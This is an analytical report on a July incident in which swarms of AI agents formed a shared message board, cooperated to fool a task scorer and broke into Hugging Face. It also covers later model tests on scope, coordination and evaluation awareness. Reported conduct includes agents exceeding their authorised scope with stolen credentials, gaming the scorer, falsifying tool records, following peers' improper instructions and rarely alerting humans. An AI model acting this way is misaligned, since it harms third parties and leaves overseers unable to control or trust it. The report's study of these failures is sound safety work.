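On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake and set off an action. About half an hour later, the first agent published a key that others could use to check its signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages between them.

OpenAI describes the board in similar terms, as a structured system for sorting and addressing messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts between agents.

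### Agents that risked their own task

Some agents risked failing their runs so that others could learn what the scorer did after a submission. They were all trying to find this out, but no agent could do so for itself because its run ended when it submitted. Agent 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board once scoring began. The agent that left it would never see the report, and a fault in the program could spoil the scoring and fail that agent's run.

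Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July, and a few reports came back. PHASEONE[big] later put other agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit more volunteers. On 11 July one volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen agents, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later volunteers used it to design their own attempts. So agents proposed jobs and others accepted them, their different contributions fitted together, and other agents used the result.

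Another agent, 53927, agreed to try something that might permanently crash its machine. It announced the experiment, and its transcript ends there. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

It is less clear how much these agents were giving up. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They also pressed agents that had already seen a flag obtained by the shortcut, telling them their score was lost anyway. One recruit with a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. Another, KAM1196A, promised to take part, tried to delay for two hours, and apparently gave in when a third agent urged it to keep its word. It also thought it had already damaged its chances.

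Agent 49903, which first proposed the reporting program, was more careful with its own run. As its turn to submit approached, it estimated that a more ambitious version had a more than 10% chance of failing and offered little benefit. It deleted its program a few minutes before submitting.

OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the flags that these agents thought had ruined their chances. But their motives depend on what they believed, and most of the volunteers we know about thought they were giving up little. An agent interested only in passing would still have had no reason to help, so these cases are good evidence that agents were willing to help when they thought they had little to lose. They are weaker evidence that agents would sacrifice a run they expected to pass.

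### How well the cooperation worked

Much of the organisation worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and none did. Another asked everyone to hold off on a shared project, then found that someone had overwritten it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The first agents to leave reporting programs behind kept setting them off by accident and apologised for the false alarms.

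Agents both corrected and spread mistakes on the board while studying machine resets. Some agents' machines occasionally restarted, and agents on the board tried to find out why, hoping to use what they learned. An early theory was that memory shortages caused the restarts, but other agents then reported restarts with no shortage. Agents later began predicting restarts from a few observations. One told a team to prepare for a restart that didn't come when predicted, and others quickly refuted its theory. Another agent later made the same kind of mistake and persuaded several agents to hurry their experiments.

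By the end of 13 July the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even in a long run. They also say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some experiments required more than one agent, because another agent had to read the result after the volunteer's run had ended.

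The board may have made its members worse off in one important respect. Submitting a flag obtained by the shortcut would have earned a pass, but agents on the board sometimes warned newcomers not even to look at such a flag. The newcomers could have got the same idea from the *ExploitGym* paper, but an agent working alone that had a flag and little budget left might well have submitted it.

The agents could still have been coordinating, since human teams also lose files and spread rumours, but these failures count against the idea that they were an efficient swarm. The evidence of coordination is also thinner than the number of stories suggests. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for joint projects and team structures but had little time to read the results. They also warn that the AI model that selected many of their examples may have exaggerated how well the agents worked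 together.

### What the joining rates measure

Either almost none or almost all of the agents joined the attack, depending on which agents one counts. In the table, "tens of thousands" of agents is assumed to mean at least 20,000.

| Which agents | How many | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launched agents that used the main board | About 1,200 of at least 20,000, or at most 6% | How often an agent both came across the board and used it |
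| Board users that joined the attack | About 700 of 1,200, or 58% | How many took part at any point, including briefly |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack that quickly joined it | Over 90% of 533 | How established members responded when the group found a new target |

Most of the 94% of agents that didn't take part may never have seen the board, so the 6% figure doesn't show how many declined. Nobody has published a count of agents that saw the board and left.

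The 58% probably understates how willing board users were to attack, because some of the 670 or so who weren't established agents must have finished before the attack began and had no chance to join. At most 220 of those 670, about a third, took part, since at least 480 of the 700 attackers were among the 533 established agents.

The figure of over 90% is the most alarming and also the most selective, because it covers only agents that had already spent hours on a board devoted largely to cheating. It is strong evidence of what such a group does when an opportunity appears, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do if someone simply offered it the chance to attack a company. The attackers made up at most 3.5% of all the agents launched.

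### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July, and label the reasons each gave.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
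| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The labels overlap, and the average agent received between three and four of them. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully, so small differences between the rows mean little.

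The model also assigned each agent one main reason for joining. For about 60% it was understanding or reaching the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' runs. Helping others could have been the main reason for only about 10%. Most of the attackers seem to have joined because they expected to find something that would help them pass their own task.

But a trick for fooling the scorer would have helped every stuck agent on the board, so an agent looking for one was serving both itself and the group, and the labels can't separate the two. Many agents also had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face could help them. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's leaders, thought that other agents' logs might contain something new and noted that it had enough budget to help the others.

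The agents' behavior when their interests differed is more informative. Agents usually shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in exchange for help. Agents did prefer work that also served their own task, but the investigators noticed none that tried to steer everyone else towards its own problem while contributing nothing. So most agents joined the attack because of a shared interest, and they also tended to help each other when it took little effort, which made the group more productive.

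### Knowing the attack was out of scope

Most of the attackers probably knew that they were exceeding their task, but the evidence doesn't show that all of them did. Agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues sampled often described the activity as unintended. Those samples, of 10 to 30 transcripts, came from a set of about 285 that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen agents thought the attack was allowed, up to about 10% of the set could have thought so, or up to 26% if the sample was only ten.

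Refusals were rare. One agent worked out that another was uploading malicious datasets, called this malicious and decided to stay out of it. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing so on ethical grounds but kept using its stolen Hugging Face credentials.

In a third case, an agent found that it could send email from a customer's hijacked system and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it. Apparently 38148C was the same agent that posted the stolen logins and made the first break-in at Hugging Face. It evidently had some idea of a limit, but one that ruled out emailing a stranger and still allowed breaking into a company.

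One agent that acknowledged the attack was out of scope gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Hardly any agents considered telling a human.

### Three other explanations

Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken one another's messages as instructions. Models learn to follow instructions, and a message that assigns a job looks much like one from a user. Some transcripts fit this well. KAM1196A reasoned that it should obey the collective. Another agent treated the board as an authority that could grant permission, deciding that it was free to use some cloud credentials because nobody there had asked it to hold off.

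Obedience explains only part of what happened. Of the 100 agents in the table, 25 had a label for an assignment or division of labour, so about three-quarters apparently joined without being told to. Agents also argued, delayed and vetoed. When PHASEONE10841 posted its first request for help, it hadn't received any instructions from other agents.

OpenAI similarly writes that messages caused other models to "deviate from their goal". That description is doubtful for most of the attackers. Many were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, and almost all of those in the table were still trying to get past the scorer. The messages changed how they tried to pass more than they changed their goal.

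Another possible explanation is that most of the agents shared the same weights, the internal parameters of a model. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the same research model, so they would tend to find the same plans reasonable. That could explain why so few objected and why so many joined at once. It can't explain how D took over B's job or how volunteers built on another agent's results, because both required information that only another agent had.

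OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and it believes the habit carried over to the message board. Such training would explain why agents readily treated strangers on the board as colleagues. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since an agent trained for teamwork might also be quicker to accept a colleague's orders. The July transcripts alone can't show how much each factor contributed, because every agent on the board had seen the messages and nearly all were the same model.

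### Experiments on cooperation without instructions

The July incident prompted a controlled experiment, which can vary one condition at a time. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use one another's work when nobody had told them that other agents existed.

Each trial had four agents with short arithmetic tasks. The instructions described a storage space as part of each agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. Two of the agents each had half of the same calculation. In one trial, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which makes 34, and its partner had to add up the digits of 659838, which makes 39. Both then had to report the product, 1,326. Neither could see the other's number, so the only way to be sure of the answer was to find the partner's result in the storage space.

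The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them 50 times. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in all 50 trials, and both partners gave the right answer in 48. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read another's entry in all 40 valid trials, but Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in only 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agents never did. More capable models were not consistently more likely to read another agent's entry.

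A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written description and found much the same pattern. But when that researcher wrote new instructions for the agents, both Astra partners succeeded in only 13 of 50 trials. Abrahamsson and colleagues attribute part of the general drop under the new instructions to differences in the software.

Two further comparisons show that the agents cooperated because they shared a storage space. When each Astra agent had a private one instead, with everything else the same, joint success fell from 49 of 50 trials to none in one version of the experiment, and from 47 to none in the other. Nobody made this kind of comparison in July by running the same agents with and without access to one another's messages.

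The researchers also removed one ordinary phrase, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, Astra agents read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 trials, down from all 50. They still looked at the storage space at the start, when it was empty, but didn't go back after their partners had written to it. A small difference in instructions can decide whether agents find each other's work, which is another reason to want the full July instructions.

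The agents in this experiment may not have realised that they were cooperating, because one could save a number for its own later use and its partner could find a number under the name it needed. In the trial described above, an agent with an unrelated task opened an entry it had saved as 52 and found 77, because another agent had saved its own answer under the same name. Abrahamsson and colleagues count this as one agent reading another's work, and they stress that they measured whether information passed between agents, not whether any agent meant to pass it on. The July agents, by contrast, addressed one another by name and wrote about their "peers", so their intention to communicate is much clearer.

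Once another agent's entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 trials. In the main study, the models differed mostly in whether they wrote anything down at all. The July boards were similar in that few agents started a board, but many quickly joined one.

Other experiments suggest that models don't always help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight widely used models in a game where each agent needed information that others held. Sharing it carried no penalty, and the agents had instructions to maximise the group's success. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible result, while others stayed below 20%, partly because they withheld information for no benefit to themselves. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. If some models fail to help even when told to, the generosity on the July board probably reflects something about OpenAI's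 models, which makes trained teamwork a more likely explanation.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents working together without practice rely heavily on the meanings of words in their surroundings, which may help explain how a few words in a folder name could start a message board. These cues can also suggest competing plans, and agents coordinate less well when they don't choose between them consistently.

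Similarity between agents also seems to matter. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite work by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. This is consistent with the coordination on the board, where about 90% of the agents were copies of one research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also managed to use it. Abrahamsson and colleagues did exploratory runs with Sol and released the data, but left those runs out of their analysis.

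## Whether training taught the behaviour, and whether it would appear in ordinary use

The agents that built the July message board couldn't have read the old one, because OpenAI had erased it. But a habit rewarded in training can persist after the messages it began with are erased, and OpenAI thinks its research model picked up the message-board habit this way. That would make the July test less of an anomaly, and raises the question of whether the models that customers use have the same habit.

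### From an official channel to an improvised one

OpenAI trains its models for teamwork with a collaboration tool that lets a model start a few helper agents, give each one part of a job and exchange information with them. Models learn to work together in training tasks where doing so helps.

In rare cases, agents without the tool found substitutes. OpenAI says an agent would first write a note into some shared system, often as a memory aid or to see how the system worked. Another agent would find the note and sometimes infer that other agents were around and that it could work with them through that system. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which an agent posts its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19.

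OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour, which implies that some of these attempts earned reward. It believes the agents were applying what they had learned with the official tool to a situation where they didn't have it. By July, they would have been more likely to try using the package store as a message board.

Blocked tasks make this kind of learning much more likely. Suppose 1,000 agents attempt a task that nobody can do as intended, and 998 fail while two pass by swapping answers. Those two passes are the only successes the training algorithm can reinforce. If 600 agents could pass the task honestly, two cheating passes would have little effect.

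Reward explains why agents would read notes more easily than it explains why they would write them. An agent that finds an answer in a note can pass because of it, but the agent that left the answer gains nothing unless another agent replies. The writer may benefit too if its message offers one answer and asks for another. Training also reinforces whole attempts, so a useless note can become more common because it was part of an attempt that passed.

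It is harder to explain the July volunteers that risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Training would have discouraged taking that risk if it scored each agent only on its own result, but could have encouraged it if it scored teams on their joint result. OpenAI doesn't say how it scores agents that work together.

Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but that doesn't show that the collaboration tool caused the tendency. The research model was in training while the old board existed, so it may have been rewarded for using that board. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which never trained with OpenAI's tool, also left notes for other agents in AISI's test, though Anthropic may have taught it teamwork in some other way.

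The obvious test is to train two copies of a small model on the same tasks, giving only one the collaboration tool, and then compare how quickly each leaves notes in a shared folder. OpenAI hasn't reported such a comparison.

### What rose during training, and what didn't

After the incident, OpenAI went back through the reasoning, actions and final answers from millions of past attempts. It published trends from training runs that contributed to the research model. (A training run is the whole process of training a model and includes a great many attempts.)

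In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing another agent data it wasn't supposed to have, rose sharply. As one of the training runs went on, agents also probed their surroundings more and more often for unintended ways to finish a task. Cheating in general rose too, although most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in the history of a piece of code. OpenAI points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

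The total could have stayed flat while serious cases rose steeply if serious cases were a small part of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of attempts involved unauthorised messages throughout, and that serious cases grew from 0.01% to 0.1% of attempts. Serious cases would have become ten times as common with hardly any effect on the total.

The flat total fits poorly with the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation, though. If training had rewarded agents for contacting one another, contact should have become more common. The trends fit better if training rewarded only the messages that delivered something useful.

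OpenAI's discussion of the charts gives no starting or final rates, so "rose sharply" could mean from one attempt in a million to ten in a million, or from 1% to 10%. The chart of serious communication has an expanded vertical scale, which makes a small rise look larger than it would on the scale of the chart beside it. The chart of probing covers only "some part of training". OpenAI also does not show the same measurements for a model that took no part in the July attack. That comparison would help readers tell whether the rise was peculiar to the research model or normal for all OpenAI's models.

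The rise could also have other causes. A model becomes more capable during training, so it may succeed at things it was already inclined to try. If agents had been leaving a growing amount of material in the shared store, later agents would have had more to find and share, even if their habits hadn't changed. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined these possibilities. Training was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation, and OpenAI removed from their report some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

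### What a hundredfold reduction leaves

The main reason to expect better behaviour in ordinary use is that customers get a model with more instructions and controls around it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with its production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) than with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to test research models.

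OpenAI's report is inconsistent about which product this result is for. One passage names the ChatGPT harness and system prompt, and a later one names those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The passages may describe two experiments, or one of them may name the wrong product. A result for Codex would be more useful, because Codex agents write code and run commands much as the July agents did. OpenAI says the Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds.

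More importantly, a reduction means little without the starting rate, which the incident report doesn't give. Suppose, for illustration, that a model broke into out-of-scope infrastructure in 5% of runs. A hundredfold cut would lower that to 0.05%, or 500 runs in a million. If the starting rate were 50%, the same cut would leave 5,000. Even 500 could matter if agents could share what they found, since one agent's discovery drew hundreds of others into the attack on Hugging Face.

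OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with that model in September, gives a possible starting rate. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby system that agents had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs. If this is the same test, a hundredfold cut would leave about 0.55%, or 5,500 runs in a million. But OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower.

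The system card also gives a more direct estimate for ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had a model regenerate the final turn of each conversation, using the production harness and prompt. Another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, or in 0.135% of tasks.

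Each simulation behind this estimate covered one final turn by one agent, so it couldn't show what happens when an agent is stuck for days or finds a message from another agent. The estimate is therefore decent evidence about everyday overreach, but almost no evidence about how agents use message boards.

Production instructions don't always help as much as the hundredfold figure suggests. OpenAI also tested models on simulated office work, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of these tests. With the policy that tells it when to ask the user first, which customers get by default, the rate fell to 8.0%, a useful improvement but only a little more than a halving. The two tests count different things, so both results can be right, but the hundredfold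 figure doesn't apply to office work.

### Filters and automatic review

OpenAI also relies on controls outside the model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it believed, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

The hacking filters would plausibly have stopped the attack itself. It is less clear that they would have stopped the first step, in which an agent leaves a note asking whether anyone has a missing file.

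Codex also has an automatic review mode, in which a second model checks any command that needs extra permissions and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Blocking most steps of a long attack would usually be enough to stop one agent, but it may not be enough against hundreds of agents that share results. To take invented figures, if a reviewer blocked 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the reviewer might catch them all or miss them all.

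The reviewer also depends on agents accepting its decisions. In another of OpenAI's tests, each run began just after the reviewer had refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, usually by trying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Most of the attempts were therefore hardly escapes, but they do show a public model continuing after a clear refusal.

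### Signs that the habit reaches public models

The July attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with its filters off, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one unreleased model. That doesn't show Sol would have started a board, because most of the agents around it were copies of the research model.

OpenAI's later tests give a better idea of Sol's own tendencies. In 43% of a representative sample of its runs on the decoy test, Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. It often did so without a message from anyone. Such speculation isn't misconduct, but it is the first step towards a message board.

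OpenAI then tested what agents do when they find a message board. It gave each agent a browsing task but no internet connection, and left a simulated board where the agent was likely to find it. The messages urged agents to do improper things, such as revealing private information or approving access they had no right to approve. Sol tried to communicate with the other apparent agents in 84% of the runs in which it found the board, and did what the messages asked in 52%.

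These figures are the best evidence that a public model tends to coordinate, and they come from a task that had nothing to do with hacking. They also strengthen the suggestion that agents in July took one another's messages as instructions. But OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, and every agent was blocked from its task, so Sol wouldn't do this in half of ordinary jobs.

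OpenAI mentions that in internal testing, which was closer to everyday use, agents communicated with other agents that belonged to the same user and ran in the same Codex harness. It doesn't say how often this happened, and none of its published tests measures it. Agents working for one person may have good reasons to share information, so the behaviour could be harmless or even helpful. Still, it suggests that agents can start communicating with each other without being given an impossible hacking task.

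On 19 July, a different unreleased model reused material left over from the attack, which is weaker evidence. OpenAI stresses that this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of how a model behaves. If so, whatever went wrong wasn't specific to the research model's post-training. But the second model's agents used what others had left, which doesn't show that they would have built a message board themselves.

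A model can also pick up a habit from another model if it is trained on that model's output. Wijk and colleagues weren't able to investigate whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's products in this way. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running models derived from the research model, so such models evidently existed, though the company doesn't say that customers ever used one. For future training, it plans stricter filtering of AI-generated data that could pass on bad behaviour.

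### Later models

GPT-6 Astra gives the first indication of whether changes in training can remove the tendency. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but its reasoning is harder to monitor. The table compares the two models. AISI's figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), and the others from OpenAI's system card.

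| Test | Scope or coordination | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy during very hard ExploitGym tasks | Scope | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or refusal of access in low-stakes office tasks | Scope | 64% | 19% |
| Drew a serious flag in simulated Codex work, with the production prompt | Scope | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an attack on outside software in AISI's simulations | Scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
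| Speculated about contacting other agents during the decoy test | Coordination | 43% | Under 4% |
| Tried to communicate on a planted message board | Coordination | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | Coordination | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match the decoy test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's results suggest that this kind of training works to some extent, which also makes it more plausible that earlier training had encouraged the behaviour. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Sol's rate varies. OpenAI's launch announcement puts it at 48% on what appears to be the same decoy test, while an updated version of the test puts it at 59.6%. Astra's rate is zero each time, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every limit in the real world.

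AISI, by contrast, reported on 28 September that Astra attempts unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models do. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that others will install. In the test, the agents had a hard cybersecurity task in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the agents could reach, so the attacks harmed nobody.

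Results from a test of one temptation evidently can't be assumed to hold for another. Astra's training may have taught it to leave a test's own infrastructure alone, but not strangers' software. Astra is also the more capable model, and an attack with many steps takes skill to complete, so part of the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% could come from greater ability rather than greater willingness.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on out-of-scope targets in AISI's early results, which OpenAI included in the system card. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This supports OpenAI's view that a production prompt can do a lot to prevent such behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that a prompt will always work. In AISI's July test, as OpenAI describes it, one Sol run included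 two unsanctioned actions even though the prompt named several systems as out of scope.

Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. That weakens both sets of results, because a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or may attack something because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had access to a near-final version for three days, found that Astra remarked on being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model from low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests.

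There is less evidence on coordination, but it is more consistent. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three measures in the table. The drop from 43% to under 4% is the least reliable of these results, because OpenAI measured it by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. The message-board test counts what agents did, so its results are harder to dismiss.

Results for the rest of the new generation are mixed. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model released later in September, tried to communicate in 26% of the runs in which it found the board, about as often as Astra, and followed the improper instructions in 11%. GPT-6 Luna did neither, although it found the board less often. It therefore seems easier to train a model not to follow strangers' instructions than not to communicate with them.

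Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The article covers only scope and gives no rates or descriptions of the tests, so the results can't be compared with the figures above. It does suggest that good scores for one version, such as Astra's, may not hold for the next.

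Ordinary use is becoming more like the July test in one respect. OpenAI had listed persistence over long tasks among the rare conditions behind the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of September, it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, and it markets their persistence as a feature. Each agent has its own cloud computer and browser.

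## How reliable the records and their analysis are

Most of what outsiders know about the July agents' messages and reasoning comes from files that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues. Hugging Face kept its own logs of the break-in, and they broadly match OpenAI's account, but nobody outside OpenAI has separate records of the agents' reasoning. Claims about why the agents acted therefore depend on the reliability of OpenAI's files and of the AI models that read most of them.

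### How complete the files are

The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board, which held about 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included chains of thought. They found most of the transcripts through a simple text search for the main board.

The investigators could easily have published on far fewer transcripts. OpenAI gave them about 80 on their first visit, at the end of July, and later another 200 or so, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then put together the larger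 set, which the investigators first saw in mid-August.

Wijk and colleagues ran the check again on that set with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a likely agent or its script, but could not trace one at all. From this, they estimate that the agents in their files wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the files contain a bit over 90% of the board's activity. With a sample of 100, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Most of the missing activity seems to be due to machine restarts, which wiped parts of many transcripts, and to transcripts that end too early.

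These estimates leave out some activity. Agents also exchanged messages outside the main board, though OpenAI thinks the board carried at least 95% of what they passed through the package store. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be in the files only if OpenAI's earlier search had caught it. The investigators also did not extend some of their early work to the larger set, including their check on whether agents knew the attack was out of scope.

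### Reconstructed times

The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those from points where an agent saw the time, such as a timestamp in a website's reply, and spaced the actions in between evenly.

They tested the method by hiding one known time and predicting it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The tests mostly cover stretches where agents saw the time often, so estimates near the start or end of a transcript could also be hours off.

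The timing is accurate enough to show that most of the agents on the board turned to Hugging Face over one morning. It is less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first, unless both posted the idea on the board, where each entry had its own timestamp.

Many agents appeared to stop at once on 12 July, and most of them probably did. Traffic on the board also fell, and Hugging Face logged about half as many actions that day as the day before. But some of the agents may have continued after their transcripts broke off. In the check of 100 messages, three had appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their writer's transcript ended.

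### Falsified records

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified, and every case the investigators detected was a small test. The true share is probably higher, because they later came across several cases their search had missed.

The agents were trying to look as if they had passed honestly, so a falsified record would tend to hide misconduct. The possibility of falsification therefore gives no reason to doubt that agents cheated or broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's logs independently record the break-in. It does weaken any finding that agents did *not* do something, since a successful falsification might leave no evidence.

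Wijk and colleagues argue that the tests they saw fell far short of falsification good enough to erase its own traces, and that they would expect to have seen cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the search would have recognised those cases. The chains of thought also offer some protection, because agents wrote openly about what they were trying to do to their records. A separate search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning found none.

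The copy of the message board may also be altered or incomplete. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing or deleting messages, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had regained control of the store, and the investigators had no transcripts from those last days.

### Why AI agents did most of the reading

Most of the transcripts contained many millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. If the average was only two million tokens, the whole set would contain about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it all, but the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices.

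The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and these agents often managed other agents. For each of twelve questions, such as whether an agent had attacked Hugging Face or had helped another agent without benefiting itself, Sol read every transcript in pieces, listed the passages that seemed relevant, and rated the importance of each. Another agent then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up the results. The write-ups came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

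The investigators caught some serious errors. While preparing one draft chart, an analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A general search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that didn't hold up. The investigators also misread things. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was usually the name of the agent that handed out hundreds of assignments.

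Wijk and colleagues believe a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made, and they expect that other errors remain. One of them semi-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). But they had no realistic alternative in the time available, and they are unusually frank about the problems.

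### A participant as the analyst

Sol had also taken part in the attack. Before that, METR (2026) tested Sol ahead of its release in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR cautions that the wording of a test's instructions can affect this rate.

One concern is that Sol would cover for other agents or for copies of itself. The investigators noticed no case of Sol lying, though they might have missed one. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage by the analysis agents, but he thinks that will probably change with future models.

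The transcripts could also have influenced Sol, because they contain many messages asking agents to join in. In a later test, OpenAI planted a message board, and Sol followed improper instructions in about half of the runs in which it found the board. There is no evidence that the transcripts influenced Sol during the investigation, where it had a different job.

Sol did show a more ordinary bias, often adopting the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account never made clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

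The investigators worry that Sol's summaries were too charitable about deception. That would make the agents look more honest than they were and weaken the finding that they rarely tried to deceive people. The investigators also worry that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, perhaps because the agents described their own work that way. That would make the accounts of teamwork less reliable.

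Not all the findings depend on Sol to the same degree.

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | Dependence on an AI model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main board | Text search of the transcripts | Low |
| 19 agents signed 429 messages | Mathematical check of each signature | Low |
| Share of messages that gave information, asked for help and so on | Fixed rules for sorting messages, mostly written by AI agents | Moderate |
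| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's reading of all the transcripts | High |
| Agents' reasons for joining | AI labels for 100 transcripts, which nobody checked carefully | Very high |

Most accounts of the incident give the figure of 700 attackers, usually without mentioning that an AI model, Sol, did the counting. But only a very inaccurate count would change what the figure means. If Sol had wrongly labelled one attacker in five, about 560 would remain.

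### Whether any agent tried to alert people

The investigators had Sol search all the transcripts for agents that warned a human about the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. Sol returned 10 hits, and between three and six of them were real. None of the agents in these cases went on to alert anyone.

Sol found three to six agents that considered alerting someone, less than 0.5% of about 1,300, but it may have missed many more. If it found only one case in ten, 30 to 60 agents considered it, or about 2% to 5%, and "rarely" would still be a fair description. The search would have had to miss at least 99% of the cases for half of the agents to have considered it.

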